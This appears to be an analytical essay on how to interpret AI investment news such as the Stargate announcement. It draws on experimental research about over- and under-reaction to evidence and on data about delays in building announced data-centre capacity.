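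Vladimir Nesov, an editor of *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, drew the opposite conclusion to Goldman's, taking Stargate as evidence that the largest AI training systems would grow more slowly. According to rumour, OpenAI had looked for new partners because Microsoft wasn't building giant training systems as fast as OpenAI wanted. If Microsoft didn't see the case for going faster, other hyperscalers might not either, and they were the companies best placed to build such systems.

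On this view, neither of the big figures was strong evidence that large training systems would be built soon. Nesov thought that the $500 billion was still only a vague plan, and that Microsoft's $80 billion might go mostly to many smaller systems for running existing models, although he had earlier taken it as a sign that the company was building a large training system that year. He also pointed out that OpenAI had a reason to want independence from Microsoft anyway, which gave it an incentive to talk about building faster but to build only as much as it needed to compete on its own. This made him less confident in the earlier signs that training systems would reach one gigawatt in 2025 and five in 2027.

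Nesov's argument is weakest on why Microsoft made its decision. Microsoft might have doubted that bigger training runs were worth the cost, as he suspected. But it might have believed in them and been unable to build quickly enough, or been unwilling to stake so much on a single customer. Only the first explanation suggests that other hyperscalers would hold back too. The right of first refusal fits all three, since it lets OpenAI go elsewhere whether Microsoft can't supply the capacity or doesn't want to.

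The three readings depend on different assumptions about what would have been built for OpenAI without the deal, so people could accept every fact in the announcement and still update in different directions. Anyone who assumes that OpenAI would have kept roughly its existing capacity will see a large increase. Belfield and Mahmood assume that someone would have spent comparable sums anyway, so for them the deal changes little. Nesov had thought it possible that Microsoft would build enormous training systems on OpenAI's schedule, so a new company with uncertain funding was a disappointment.

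They also forecast different quantities. Goldman wrote about the money at risk, Belfield and Mahmood about the scale of investment, and Nesov about the size and timing of the largest training systems. A reader could accept all three without contradiction and expect more spending by OpenAI, no great change in the industry's total, and a delay to the biggest training runs.

Later data fit the second reading best but don't prove it. New computing capacity has grown steadily since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, as Belfield and Mahmood would have expected. But growth might have slowed without Stargate, in which case the plan did matter. Total capacity is even less useful for judging Nesov's claim, because companies can buy more chips every quarter and still spread them over many small systems. Testing his claim would require comparing the largest training systems built since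 2025 with the dates he had come to doubt for one-gigawatt and five-gigawatt systems.

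## Evidence that people over-react and under-react to news

In experiments, people tend to change their minds too much when evidence is weak or striking, and too little when it is strong or builds up gradually. If they treat AI news the same way, they will overreact to a figure like Stargate's $500 billion and underreact to a long run of test results. None of these experiments used AI news, though, and AI companies' share prices are weaker evidence of people's beliefs than they seem.

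### When a large change of mind is right

Over-reaction means changing a belief by more than Bayes' rule justifies, and under-reaction means changing it by less. The size of the change alone doesn't show which has happened. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance and then gets evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. They should move to 69%, so moving to only 40% would be an under-reaction, even though it quadruples their estimate. If the evidence is only 1.1 times as likely, they should move to 10.9%, and moving to 20% would be an over-reaction.

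The AI Digest respondents who saw o3 before forecasting FrontierMath were mostly right to expect a much higher score than the others did. But a single result can't show exactly what score they should have expected. Researchers therefore often study over-reaction with coins and cards, where they can calculate the right answer.

### Striking samples and large samples

Early experiments suggested that people generally under-react. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues showed people large samples of evidence and found that they gave less extreme probabilities than the evidence justified. Psychologists call this conservatism. But in 1971 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people draw bold conclusions from small samples, even if they have been trained in statistics.

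Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) offers an explanation of both findings that he developed with Dale Griffin and that they published in full in 1992. They distinguish the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how reliable it is). For example, a glowing letter of recommendation from someone who barely knows the candidate has high strength but low weight. Tversky and Griffin argue that people respond mainly to strength.

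They tested this by asking 16 Stanford students to imagine spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five. The students didn't know which side. They saw 12 samples of spins and, for each one, estimated the probability that the coin favoured heads, with a $20 prize for the most accurate student. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each tail divides them by 1.5:

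odds that the coin favours heads = 1.5^(heads − tails)

The right answer therefore depends only on how many more heads than tails there are. The table shows six of the samples.

| Sample | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 heads, 0 tails | 77% | 85% |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 77% | 80% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 77% | 67% |
| 10 heads, 7 tails | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
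| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Ten heads and seven tails are exactly as good evidence as three heads in a row, but the students found them much less convincing. Across all 12 samples, the balance of heads and tails affected their answers nearly six times as much as the number of spins did, whereas under Bayes' rule the two matter equally. This would explain why Edwards found conservatism, since his participants saw large samples with moderate proportions. The study had only sixteen students, but a much larger experiment with cards later found the same under-reaction to repeated evidence.

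Tversky and Griffin also found that people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand, an error that seems relevant to investment news. They told some students that a coin had a 10% chance of favouring heads, and then that it had landed heads in seven of ten spins. The correct probability that it favoured heads was now 36%, but the students' median answer was 60%. Someone who hears a $500 billion plan announced confidently could similarly forget how unlikely they had thought such spending was.

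The other error was neglecting how well the evidence fitted the alternative. Fifty students judged whether a coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time, after seeing seven heads in 12 spins. When the only other possibility was a fair coin, the correct answer was 54%, and the median student gave 55%. When the other possibility was a coin that lands tails 75% of the time, the correct answer was 95%, but the median rose only to 65%. Students mostly considered how well the evidence fitted the first type of coin. A huge data-centre plan fits a future in which companies overspend on disappointing technology almost as well as it fits one of rapid AI progress. Someone who considers only the second future may treat the plan as stronger evidence of rapid progress than it is.

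### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found a simpler pattern, in which people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. They call evidence "strong" if its likelihood ratio is far from 1, which depends on both how extreme and how reliable the evidence is. They noticed that a 2019 survey of 21 experimental papers had found under-reaction to be by far the most common error, but that these experiments had hardly ever used weak evidence. When participants saw a single ball or card, it pointed to the right answer at least 60% of the time.

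To test weaker evidence, they recruited 500 people online and described two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and participants estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The two decks were almost identical in the weakest condition, while in the strongest about 95% of the cards in one deck were the same suit. The decks contained 337 or 1,665 cards, so the proportions were hard to work out. Each person did 12 rounds, and five people chosen at random could win up to $100 for accuracy.

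Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. They treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the curve that best fits the participants' answers is:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The next table uses this curve to show roughly what a typical participant would do after starting at 50%.

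| Likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Probability implied by the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52% | 54% |
| 2 | 67% | 66% |
| 10 | 91% | 84% |
| 20 | 95% | 88% |

People over-reacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and under-reacted to stronger evidence. Augenblick and colleagues think people can easily tell which way to update but not how far, so they treat evidence as closer to average strength than it is. When the two decks were identical, which made the evidence worthless, 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50%, so people don't simply react to anything they are shown. The errors shrank with practice and were smaller among people who did well on a short reasoning test, so experienced forecasters may be less prone to them.

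The pattern appeared again in a second experiment with another 500 people, in which one deck had a prior probability of a quarter, a third or a half. Participants neglected these priors much less than Tversky's students had, and hardly at all when the evidence was weak. This makes it less certain that someone reading about Stargate would ignore their earlier doubts.

In the illustrative forecasts for Stargate, the announcement had a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 or 3 for the claim that its backers would spend the full $500 billion. The curve implies almost no error at a ratio of 2 and a slight under-reaction at 3. The announcement was much weaker evidence of rapid AI progress by 2030. It justified a rise from 31.5% to 32.7%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. A typical participant in the card experiment would have treated the ratio as about 1.10 and moved to 33.6%.

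If people responded to Stargate as they did to the cards, they would update on AI progress nearly twice as much as they should, but the excess would be only about one percentage point. Anyone who became 20 points more confident in rapid progress either made another mistake, such as ignoring the alternative, or started with very different assumptions about what spending can achieve.

The theory also assumes that people know which way the evidence points. When they don't, Augenblick and colleagues expect them to under-react. The direction wasn't obvious to everyone who followed Stargate, since Nesov took it as a sign that the largest training systems would grow more slowly.

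### Basketball, bets and options

Card decks are artificial, and few people have to do this kind of arithmetic. Augenblick and colleagues therefore asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at various moments in imaginary professional games. A basket that puts a team ahead in the first quarter is weak evidence that the team will win, while one in the fourth quarter is strong evidence. The fans over-reacted to early baskets and under-reacted to late ones, and the switch came in the third quarter on average.

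The same researchers then looked at markets, using more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events and around 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. They couldn't know the correct probability of any outcome, so they compared how much the market's probabilities moved with how much its uncertainty fell. For a trader who follows Bayes' rule, the two should be equal on average. Option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away. Within about two weeks of the outcome, they moved by the right amount or too little. The sports bets had the same broad pattern.

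This is the best evidence that the effect persists when people have money at stake. It also suggests that people will over-react most often when forecasting distant events, such as the arrival of human-level AI, because today's news is usually weak evidence about them. However, prices reflect traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, and the researchers inferred how strong the news was from the time remaining.

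Whether people over-react or under-react may also depend on the question they are answering. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024), people given the same information for two tasks under-reacted when judging what state the world was in but over-reacted when forecasting what would happen next. After a big AI announcement, the same person might therefore be too slow to accept that the industry has entered a period of faster growth and too quick to raise their forecast of next year's spending. The model in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) predicts over-reaction when the situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, and both conditions apply to AI investment.

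### A large sum and a slow series

The experiments mostly predict that people will over-react to Stargate's headline figure. The sum was enormous, but the partners had secured little of the money, so in Tversky's terms the figure had high strength and low weight. SoftBank's reported $15 billion was smaller but better backed, so the experiments predict that people will under-react to it.

The predictions for a slow series of capability results are more complicated. A single new benchmark score is usually weak evidence about the long-run pace of progress, so people may over-react to it, as Epoch AI's reviewer did to o3's jump on FrontierMath. But when Augenblick and colleagues showed some participants several cards, the participants reacted less than they did to a single card with the same total evidential value. Someone could therefore over-react to each new model and still under-react when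 looking back over a year of results.

Surveys of economic and financial forecasters give another reason to expect under-reaction to steady trends. According to *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025), which summarises this research, over-reaction is the more common error, but under-reaction becomes more common the longer changes in a series tend to last and the shorter the period the forecast covers.

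AI capability is very persistent, since the best score to date can't normally fall. The LEAP experts' forecasts of METR's time horizon followed the trend for 2026 but were far below it for later years, whereas the surveys would lead us to expect too much extrapolation over the longer period. People may forecast AI differently from inflation and interest rates, unless the slowdown these experts expect turns out to be real.

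### Share prices after AI news

Two large share-price moves look like over-reactions to AI news. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion, as investors worried about DeepSeek's R1 model. The shares later rose to new records. On 10 September 2025, Oracle's shares rose 36% after the company disclosed $455 billion of contracted future revenue, much of it from OpenAI. By December they had fallen below their pre-disclosure price.

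The later reversals in Nvidia's and Oracle's share prices don't prove that investors were at first too pessimistic about Nvidia and too optimistic about Oracle, because new information arrived in the meantime. A Bayesian who raises a belief after one piece of news will often lower it after the next, and the first change may still have been right. To show over-reaction, we would need many similar announcements after which prices tended to move back, so that an investor could have predicted the reversal.

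Nvidia's shares fell a week after DeepSeek released R1, so some of the information that alarmed investors was already public. They may have been slow to notice it and then over-reacted, or they may have needed a week to work out what it meant. Someone who looked at only one day's price would miss the first possibility.

Even if investors over-reacted, their mistake may not have been about AI capability. Nvidia's value depends on how many chips it can sell and at what profit. Investors could have seen R1 as evidence that AI was improving faster than expected with fewer chips, and so raised their forecasts of AI progress while selling Nvidia shares, which would have lowered the price. Others thought cheaper AI would increase demand for chips, but they could have agreed with the sellers about how capable R1 was.

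Oracle's value depended on whether OpenAI could pay its bills, how much Oracle would have to borrow to build the data centres, and whether competitors would reduce its profits. Small changes in these beliefs can have a large effect on the price. Suppose a contract will bring in $100 billion if the customer pays, and the supplier has to spend $70 billion on buildings and chips either way. With a 90% chance of payment, the contract is worth $20 billion to the supplier:

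(0.9 × $100 billion) − $70 billion = $20 billion

If the chance of payment falls from 90% to 80%, the contract's value halves to $10 billion, even if nobody has changed their mind about what AI will be able to do.

The psychology of news can still affect prices. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) reports two experiments with laboratory markets, in which the strength and weight of information affected prices and traders' wealth as well as their confidence. So traders don't necessarily correct one another's errors. But the researchers controlled the information in those markets, which nobody can do for Oracle or Nvidia.

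An event study would test for over-reaction better than share-price moves on a few famous days. It would measure how far companies' shares moved relative to the rest of the market after a large number of AI spending announcements, and whether they moved back over the following weeks. The rises in SoftBank's and Oracle's shares after Stargate are only two observations of one event. Even a good event study would measure over-reaction in expected profits rather than expected AI progress, because an investor who expects AI to improve rapidly may still sell a company's shares if they think it is wasting its money.

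### Specialists who expected too little spending

Analysts' forecasts of capital expenditure are easier to interpret than share prices, because they concern a single quantity that companies later report. According to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, analysts began both 2024 and 2025 expecting the hyperscalers' capital expenditure to grow by about 20%, and both times it grew by more than 50%. The forecasts were much too low even while the public was hearing about many enormous spending plans. Forecasts for 2026 can't be scored until the companies report the full year.

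Specialists who under-react to a persistent trend would miss in this way, but so could specialists whose forecasts are always too low for reasons that have nothing to do with news. You could separate the two explanations by looking at how analysts revise their forecasts during the year. If spending tends to exceed their forecasts most after they have just raised them, the revisions were too small and the analysts are under-reacting. If the misses are equally large whether or not the analysts have changed their forecasts, they are probably biased. The two years of misses also come from the same boom, so they are closer to one observation than to two.

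Analysts may also have trusted the companies' guidance too much. They often base their forecasts on what managers have told investors to expect, so cautious guidance leads to cautious forecasts. In that case, the analysts misjudged how reliable the guidance was, which is a question of weight in Tversky's sense.

The misses show that some people can over-react to announcements while others under-react to actual spending. A member of the public can believe too readily that Stargate will spend $500 billion while professional analysts underestimate what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will spend next year. It would be a mistake to correct the first error by assuming all forecasts of AI spending are too high.

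### Looking for a response in AGI dates

The most direct test would be whether people changed their forecasts of AI progress when they heard about Stargate. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus seem well suited to this because they record how the crowd's expected date for AGI changes from day to day. But any change in late January 2025 could also have been a response to R1, which came out the day before the Stargate announcement, and the people who updated their forecasts that week may not have been typical of the other forecasters.

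The justified response was also tiny. A rise of about one percentage point in the probability of rapid progress would barely move a median date, and ordinary variation in a crowd forecast could easily hide the change. A jump of a year or more would suggest over-reaction only if nothing else had happened that week. A flat forecast could reflect either the correct update or no update.

A simple experiment could avoid these problems. Researchers could ask a large group how likely AI is to reach some milestone by 2030, show a random half a real investment announcement they hadn't heard about, and then ask everyone again. Beforehand, they would also ask each person how likely the announcement would be if AI were going to reach the milestone, and how likely if it weren't. The ratio of the two answers is that person's likelihood ratio, so the researchers could compare the actual change with the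 one Bayes' rule requires. Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that people over-react to AI investment news rests mainly on an analogy with coins, cards and basketball games.

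## How much announced data-centre capacity gets built

Companies build much less data-centre capacity than they announce, and they often finish it late. By November 2026, 22 months after the Stargate announcement, about an eighth of the capacity planned at its American sites was running. The largest technology companies, however, have kept raising their yearly spending plans and then spent the money, so their initial plans were too low. How much to discount an announcement therefore depends on whether it is about planned capacity or a company's spending for the year.

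### From a statement to working chips

A data centre goes through about seven stages before it adds any computing power, and companies announce figures in gigawatts at all of them.

| Stage | What a figure in gigawatts counts | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | What a company hopes to build | It may not find a site, a customer or the money |
| Letter of intent | What two companies hope to agree on | The talks may fail |
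| Signed contract | What a customer has agreed to lease or buy | Either side may use a clause to delay or leave |
| Closed financing | What lenders and investors have agreed to fund | Costs may rise, or officials may refuse a permit |
| Construction | Buildings in progress, or sometimes just cleared land | Equipment and power may arrive late |
| Power connected | What the grid or an on-site plant can supply | Installing and testing the chips may take months |
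| Chips running | What customers can use | Breakdowns |

A company's total capacity can vary widely depending on which stage of development is counted. IREN builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them. According to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*, it recently had 0.1 gigawatts in operation, over 5 gigawatts of "secured" power and more than 35 gigawatts "in development". Its co-chief executive told investors that much of the capacity in development was at an early stage and that some of it would never get a grid connection.

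Preliminary agreements can lapse quickly. In August 2026 TensorWave, a cloud company, made a preliminary deal to lease up to 650 megawatts at a campus the developer Fermi is planning near Amarillo, Texas. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that the deal lapsed within months because the two companies missed their deadline to complete it. Fermi then announced a 600-megawatt agreement with an unnamed hyperscaler. Adding the two announcements together would give 1,250 megawatts of demand for a campus with no completed lease. The second agreement is better evidence than the first because the customer promised $200 million in advance.

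The stages don't always happen in this order. *Data Center Projects Outstrip Power Supply, CBRE Says* (Beck, 2026) reports that developers increasingly break ground even though available power is dwindling, and that projects take longer to finish as a result. At Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, land clearing began in August 2025. According to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, the company building the site's gas plant had a permit for only 709 megawatts, less than half of what the campus needs, until it got one for 2,582 megawatts in November 2026. A photograph of steel frames is therefore good evidence that a building is going up, but not that it will have electricity.

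"Under construction" and "operational" have several meanings. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from the first visible land clearing, while Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres, waits for foundations and steel. At Project Jupiter, Stargate's site in New Mexico, construction began in September 2025 by the looser standard, but Cleanview had seen no vertical construction by April 2026. Some companies call a site operational when it draws power, and others when the chips are online. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed.

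A data centre's capacity in gigawatts can refer to IT power, which is what the computers can draw, or to total facility power, which also includes cooling and other equipment and is usually 20% to 50% higher. The Shackelford site's capacity is 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2 gigawatts of total facility power. Comparing one company's IT power with another's total facility power could make two identical sites appear very different in size.

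Figures in dollars are even harder to compare. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* puts an empty building with its power equipment at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The head of Crusoe, which built Stargate's first site at Abilene, gives $19.2 billion with the gas plants included. Epoch AI's estimates for five Stargate sites, which evidently include the chips, come to about $217 billion for 7.9 gigawatts of total power, or $27 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Stargate's goal of 10 gigawatts would cost about $275 billion, a little over half its goal of $500 billion. The $500 billion may include costs that Epoch AI leaves out, such as power plants, or it may just be a round number. Stargate could reach its goal in gigawatts and still fall far short of its goal in dollars, so a forecast has to specify which it means.

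### Counting the same capacity twice

Several companies can announce the same gigawatt because each has a different role in it. At Abilene, Crusoe built the data centre, Nvidia made the chips, Oracle owns them and OpenAI uses them. All four could truthfully include the whole site in their totals.

This makes OpenAI's agreements with its suppliers easy to add up incorrectly. In 2025 it signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips, and agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of data centres. These figures add up to 20.5 gigawatts. But Oracle's data centres need chips, and if they all come from Nvidia or AMD under those agreements, the true total is 16 gigawatts. OpenAI's cloud contract with Amazon overlaps with the Nvidia figure in the same way wherever Amazon uses Nvidia's chips.

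New announcements can also include capacity that was already announced. After its deal with Fermi lapsed, TensorWave announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing power based on AMD chips. ServerNews describes this as a development of the existing partnership between OpenAI and AMD. If so, the agreement makes part of that partnership's planned 6 gigawatts more likely to be built but doesn't increase the total.

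Announced spending can also be counted more than once. OpenAI (2025) valued its partnership with Oracle at more than $300 billion over five years. The same money can appear as a commitment by OpenAI, as future revenue at Oracle, as Oracle's capital expenditure once it buys equipment, and as sales at Nvidia. Adding up announcements from only one level of the supply chain, such as data centres or chip orders, avoids this double counting.

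Requests for electricity contain duplicates as well, because developers can apply in several places and build in only one. Developers have asked the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, quotes the head of the state's utility regulator as saying "a lot of that load will not actually come here." Texas now makes applicants disclose duplicate requests, and ERCOT has been auditing the queue, with a report due on 10 December 2026.

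### Stargate since January 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more American sites. Together with Abilene and some projects with the cloud company CoreWeave, these brought Stargate to nearly 7 gigawatts of "planned capacity". OpenAI said it was on a clear path to "securing" the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that by April 2026 Stargate had passed 10 gigawatts and was "ahead of schedule". More than 3 gigawatts had been added in the previous 90 days. So unless the total was well above 10 gigawatts by April, OpenAI probably missed its target of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025 by a few months.

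OpenAI had secured the 10 gigawatts of capacity through agreements, but very little of it was running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of seven American sites, found only about 0.3 gigawatts in operation that month, all at Abilene. Epoch AI had originally estimated 0.6 gigawatts because satellite images showed four buildings that looked complete. It lowered its estimate after Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which was enough for only two of the buildings.

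The next table shows how far each site had progressed at the latest check in 2026. The planned figures are for total facility power.

| Site | Planned | Latest known state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September, probably all eight running in November | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Construction well under way in October | November 2028 |
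| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Structural work on the main buildings in June | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel and roofing on the first building in March | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Two buildings about half roofed in July | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Work begun on a third building in October | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April | Unknown |

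If all of Abilene is running, it accounts for 1.2 of about 9.6 gigawatts, or roughly 12%. Oracle has confirmed that three-quarters of it is running. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates the date for the last two buildings from how long an earlier one took. The 12% figure also leaves out the computing power OpenAI rents elsewhere, some of which the company counts towards Stargate.

Crusoe began building Abilene before Stargate was announced, so none of the capacity known to be running comes from a site that the partners added afterwards. This is about what anyone should have expected, because most of the newer sites broke ground only in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a typical time of two to two and a half years from clearing land to having 1 gigawatt in operation. The low figure would be evidence of failure only if it persisted into 2028.

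Missed dates are more informative. Crusoe built the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. According to building permits, it planned to finish the next two in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they were running by late May, but Cleanview says they were still offline in June. Oracle confirmed in September that they had been delivered, so they were between two and six months late. OpenAI made its "ahead of schedule" claim during this delay. It was signing contracts quickly while the builders were falling behind, and readers could easily confuse the two schedules.

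The later sites have slipped further. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* gave an expected completion date of 2026 for Shackelford. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* now gives August 2027 as the expected date for the first building to start operating, and November 2028 for the tenth. The delay is at least eight months if the earlier date referred to the first building, and nearly two years if it referred to the campus.

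In September 2025, OpenAI also said that Milam and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months, by March 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam to take until the end of 2028, 21 months late. A typical construction time would have it finished around January 2028, about 10 months late. Lordstown was supposed to be operational in 2026, but in April Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-centre construction there.

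### Dropped sites and a legal notice

OpenAI has also abandoned some of its plans. In September 2025 it counted a possible 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene towards the capacity it was developing with Oracle. The plan later grew to 900 megawatts, and in March 2026 OpenAI rejected it, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere. OpenAI also paused its Stargate project in Britain and dropped a site in Norway.

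Microsoft took the Abilene expansion instead, and by October Crusoe had started a 450-megawatt building there. Delay and cancellation rates based on individual deals will therefore overstate how much capacity AI as a whole loses.

Oracle sent the developer of Project Jupiter a notice under force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a company from its obligations when events outside its control get in the way. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to delay its payments if the site isn't ready by the target date in 2028, not to leave the deal. Oracle responded to the reports by saying that the project "remains on our planned schedule", and the owner of the construction company said the notice didn't change anyone's financial commitments.

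The notice is modest evidence of a delay. A tenant that thought the site would probably be on time might still send one as a precaution, but a worried tenant would be more likely to. Oracle's reassurance is weaker evidence, because the company would probably have given it either way. Another reason for concern is that in March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas for the site to generate its own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* had already added a year to the completion date given in a permit filing before the notice became public.

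Five large sites, with 8.1 gigawatts between them, now have projected completion dates in the last quarter of 2028. Some of these dates are rough. For instance, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* relies on an environmental analysis filed for the site. The original four years end in January 2029, so there is almost no room for delay. Suppose, as an illustration, that each site has a 70% chance of being ready by then. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five are ready is:

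0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

The chance is higher if the same things would delay or speed up all of them, but it can't exceed 70%. The expected capacity is much less sensitive to this:

1.2 + (0.7 × 8.1) ≈ 6.9 gigawatts

It would be consistent to think that Stargate will probably miss its deadline and also that most of it will exist by then.

Since April, OpenAI has added a plan as large as the original one by leasing a 10-gigawatt campus, which Deutscher (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The largest AI data centre operating in November, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.2 gigawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI.

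### How often other projects slip

Sightline Climate, a research firm, followed 110 data-centre projects due in 2025 and found that 26% were late. For 2026 it counted 140 projects with 16 gigawatts of planned capacity, of which about 5 gigawatts were under construction, and expected 30% to 50% to be late.

If those percentages refer to gigawatts, the forecast for 2026 looks optimistic on Sightline's own figures. With half of the capacity delayed, 8 gigawatts would still open on time, and at least 3 of those would have to come from projects that weren't yet under construction. Even Crusoe's record-breaking buildings took a year. Sightline may have missed some construction, or the percentages may refer to the number of projects, many of which are small. If Sightline missed nothing and only the 5 gigawatts under construction opened on time, 69% of the capacity would be delayed.

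The 2026 forecast can't be scored until the year is over. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) still gave half as the upper limit for delays. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, also estimated delays at specific sites, but companies denied them. The Abilene site suggests that neither satellite images nor company statements are enough alone. Satellite images led Epoch AI to overestimate how much capacity was running there, until a statement from Oracle corrected the estimate.

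Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) has the most useful forecast for later years, because it compares what companies have announced with what the firm expects. Companies have announced 300 gigawatts of American capacity for 2027 to 2030, and Rystad Energy expects 121 gigawatts, or 40%. The share depends heavily on the date. Rystad Energy expects only 49 of the 191 gigawatts planned for 2029 and 2030. Subtracting these from the totals gives:

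2027–2028: 72 of 109 gigawatts, or 66%

2029–2030: 49 of 191 gigawatts, or 26%

Projects planned for the next two years are more likely than later ones to have land, power and a customer, and about half are already under construction. But Rystad Energy expects slow construction to delay nearly a third of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 beyond its planned year. This is close to Sightline's delay rate for 2025.

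Construction starts provide a check on these forecasts. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* reports that American developers started 38 gigawatts in the past 12 months and had 58 gigawatts under construction in November 2026. The 58 gigawatts is much more than Sightline's 5 because it includes buildings due in later years. Rystad Energy's forecast averages 30 gigawatts a year, so developers could meet it at roughly the current rate of starts. To build everything they have announced, they would need 75 gigawatts a year, about twice the current rate. This isn't impossible, since starts doubled over the past year, but they would have to double again soon.

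Construction starts fell by 28% to 8.4 gigawatts in the third quarter, then recovered in October. According to a comment under Cleanview's article, three buildings made up more than a third of October's capacity. If developers had started those a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%. A single quarter should hardly change a forecast, because a few huge campuses can determine whether it looks like a boom or a slump.

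Warnings about data centres can be as inflated as announcements. After the American midterm elections, Wilden (2026), in *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, reported the analytics firm Orennia's estimate that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk. Texas had just ended a pause on permits, and its governor-elect had promised another. But Rystad Energy thinks a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 would delay only about 3 gigawatts. Orennia's figure counts every plan that might be affected, including many that developers would probably never have built. Forecasters need an estimate of the actual effect, such as Rystad's.

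Sightline, SynMax, Rystad Energy and Cleanview all sell data or analysis about construction, which customers have more reason to buy if announcements are unreliable. These firms therefore benefit from drawing attention to delays, but they would also lose customers if they were often wrong. Epoch AI, which publishes its data for free, found similar delays at Stargate's sites, which is reassuring. However, nobody has yet published a long track record of these firms' forecasts.

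### Why spending plans err in the other direction

The capital expenditure that large companies forecast for the coming year has been a much better guide. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, after raising their plans during the year. In 2026 they raised their plans again, to at least $725 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025. Halving their guidance, as might be sensible for a campus planned for 2030, would have given an estimate that was far too low.

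Part of the difference comes from the length of the forecast. A company giving guidance for the next few quarters has already ordered many of the chips and signed many of the construction contracts it needs. A campus due in four years still needs permits, equipment, electricity and often outside financing, and a problem with any of these can delay the whole project.

Companies giving spending guidance and developers announcing sites also have different incentives. Guidance covers a company's own spending, and investors can check it against the accounts within months. Managers who are unsure how much they will spend have a reason to start with a cautious figure and raise it later. A developer has a reason to announce the largest capacity a site could ever support, because a big project attracts customers, lenders and politicians. Phrases such as "up to" and "can scale to" also make it hard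 to show that the developer was wrong.

The two figures also respond differently to the same problems. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 billion on 2 gigawatts of data centres, but prices rise by 20% and it finishes only 1.8 gigawatts:

1.8 gigawatts × $60 billion = $108 billion

It has exceeded its spending plan by 8% and missed its construction target by 10%. A company may also pay for chips long before the data centre that will house them is ready. Spending can therefore exceed plans even when construction is late, so a spending overrun does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in computing power.

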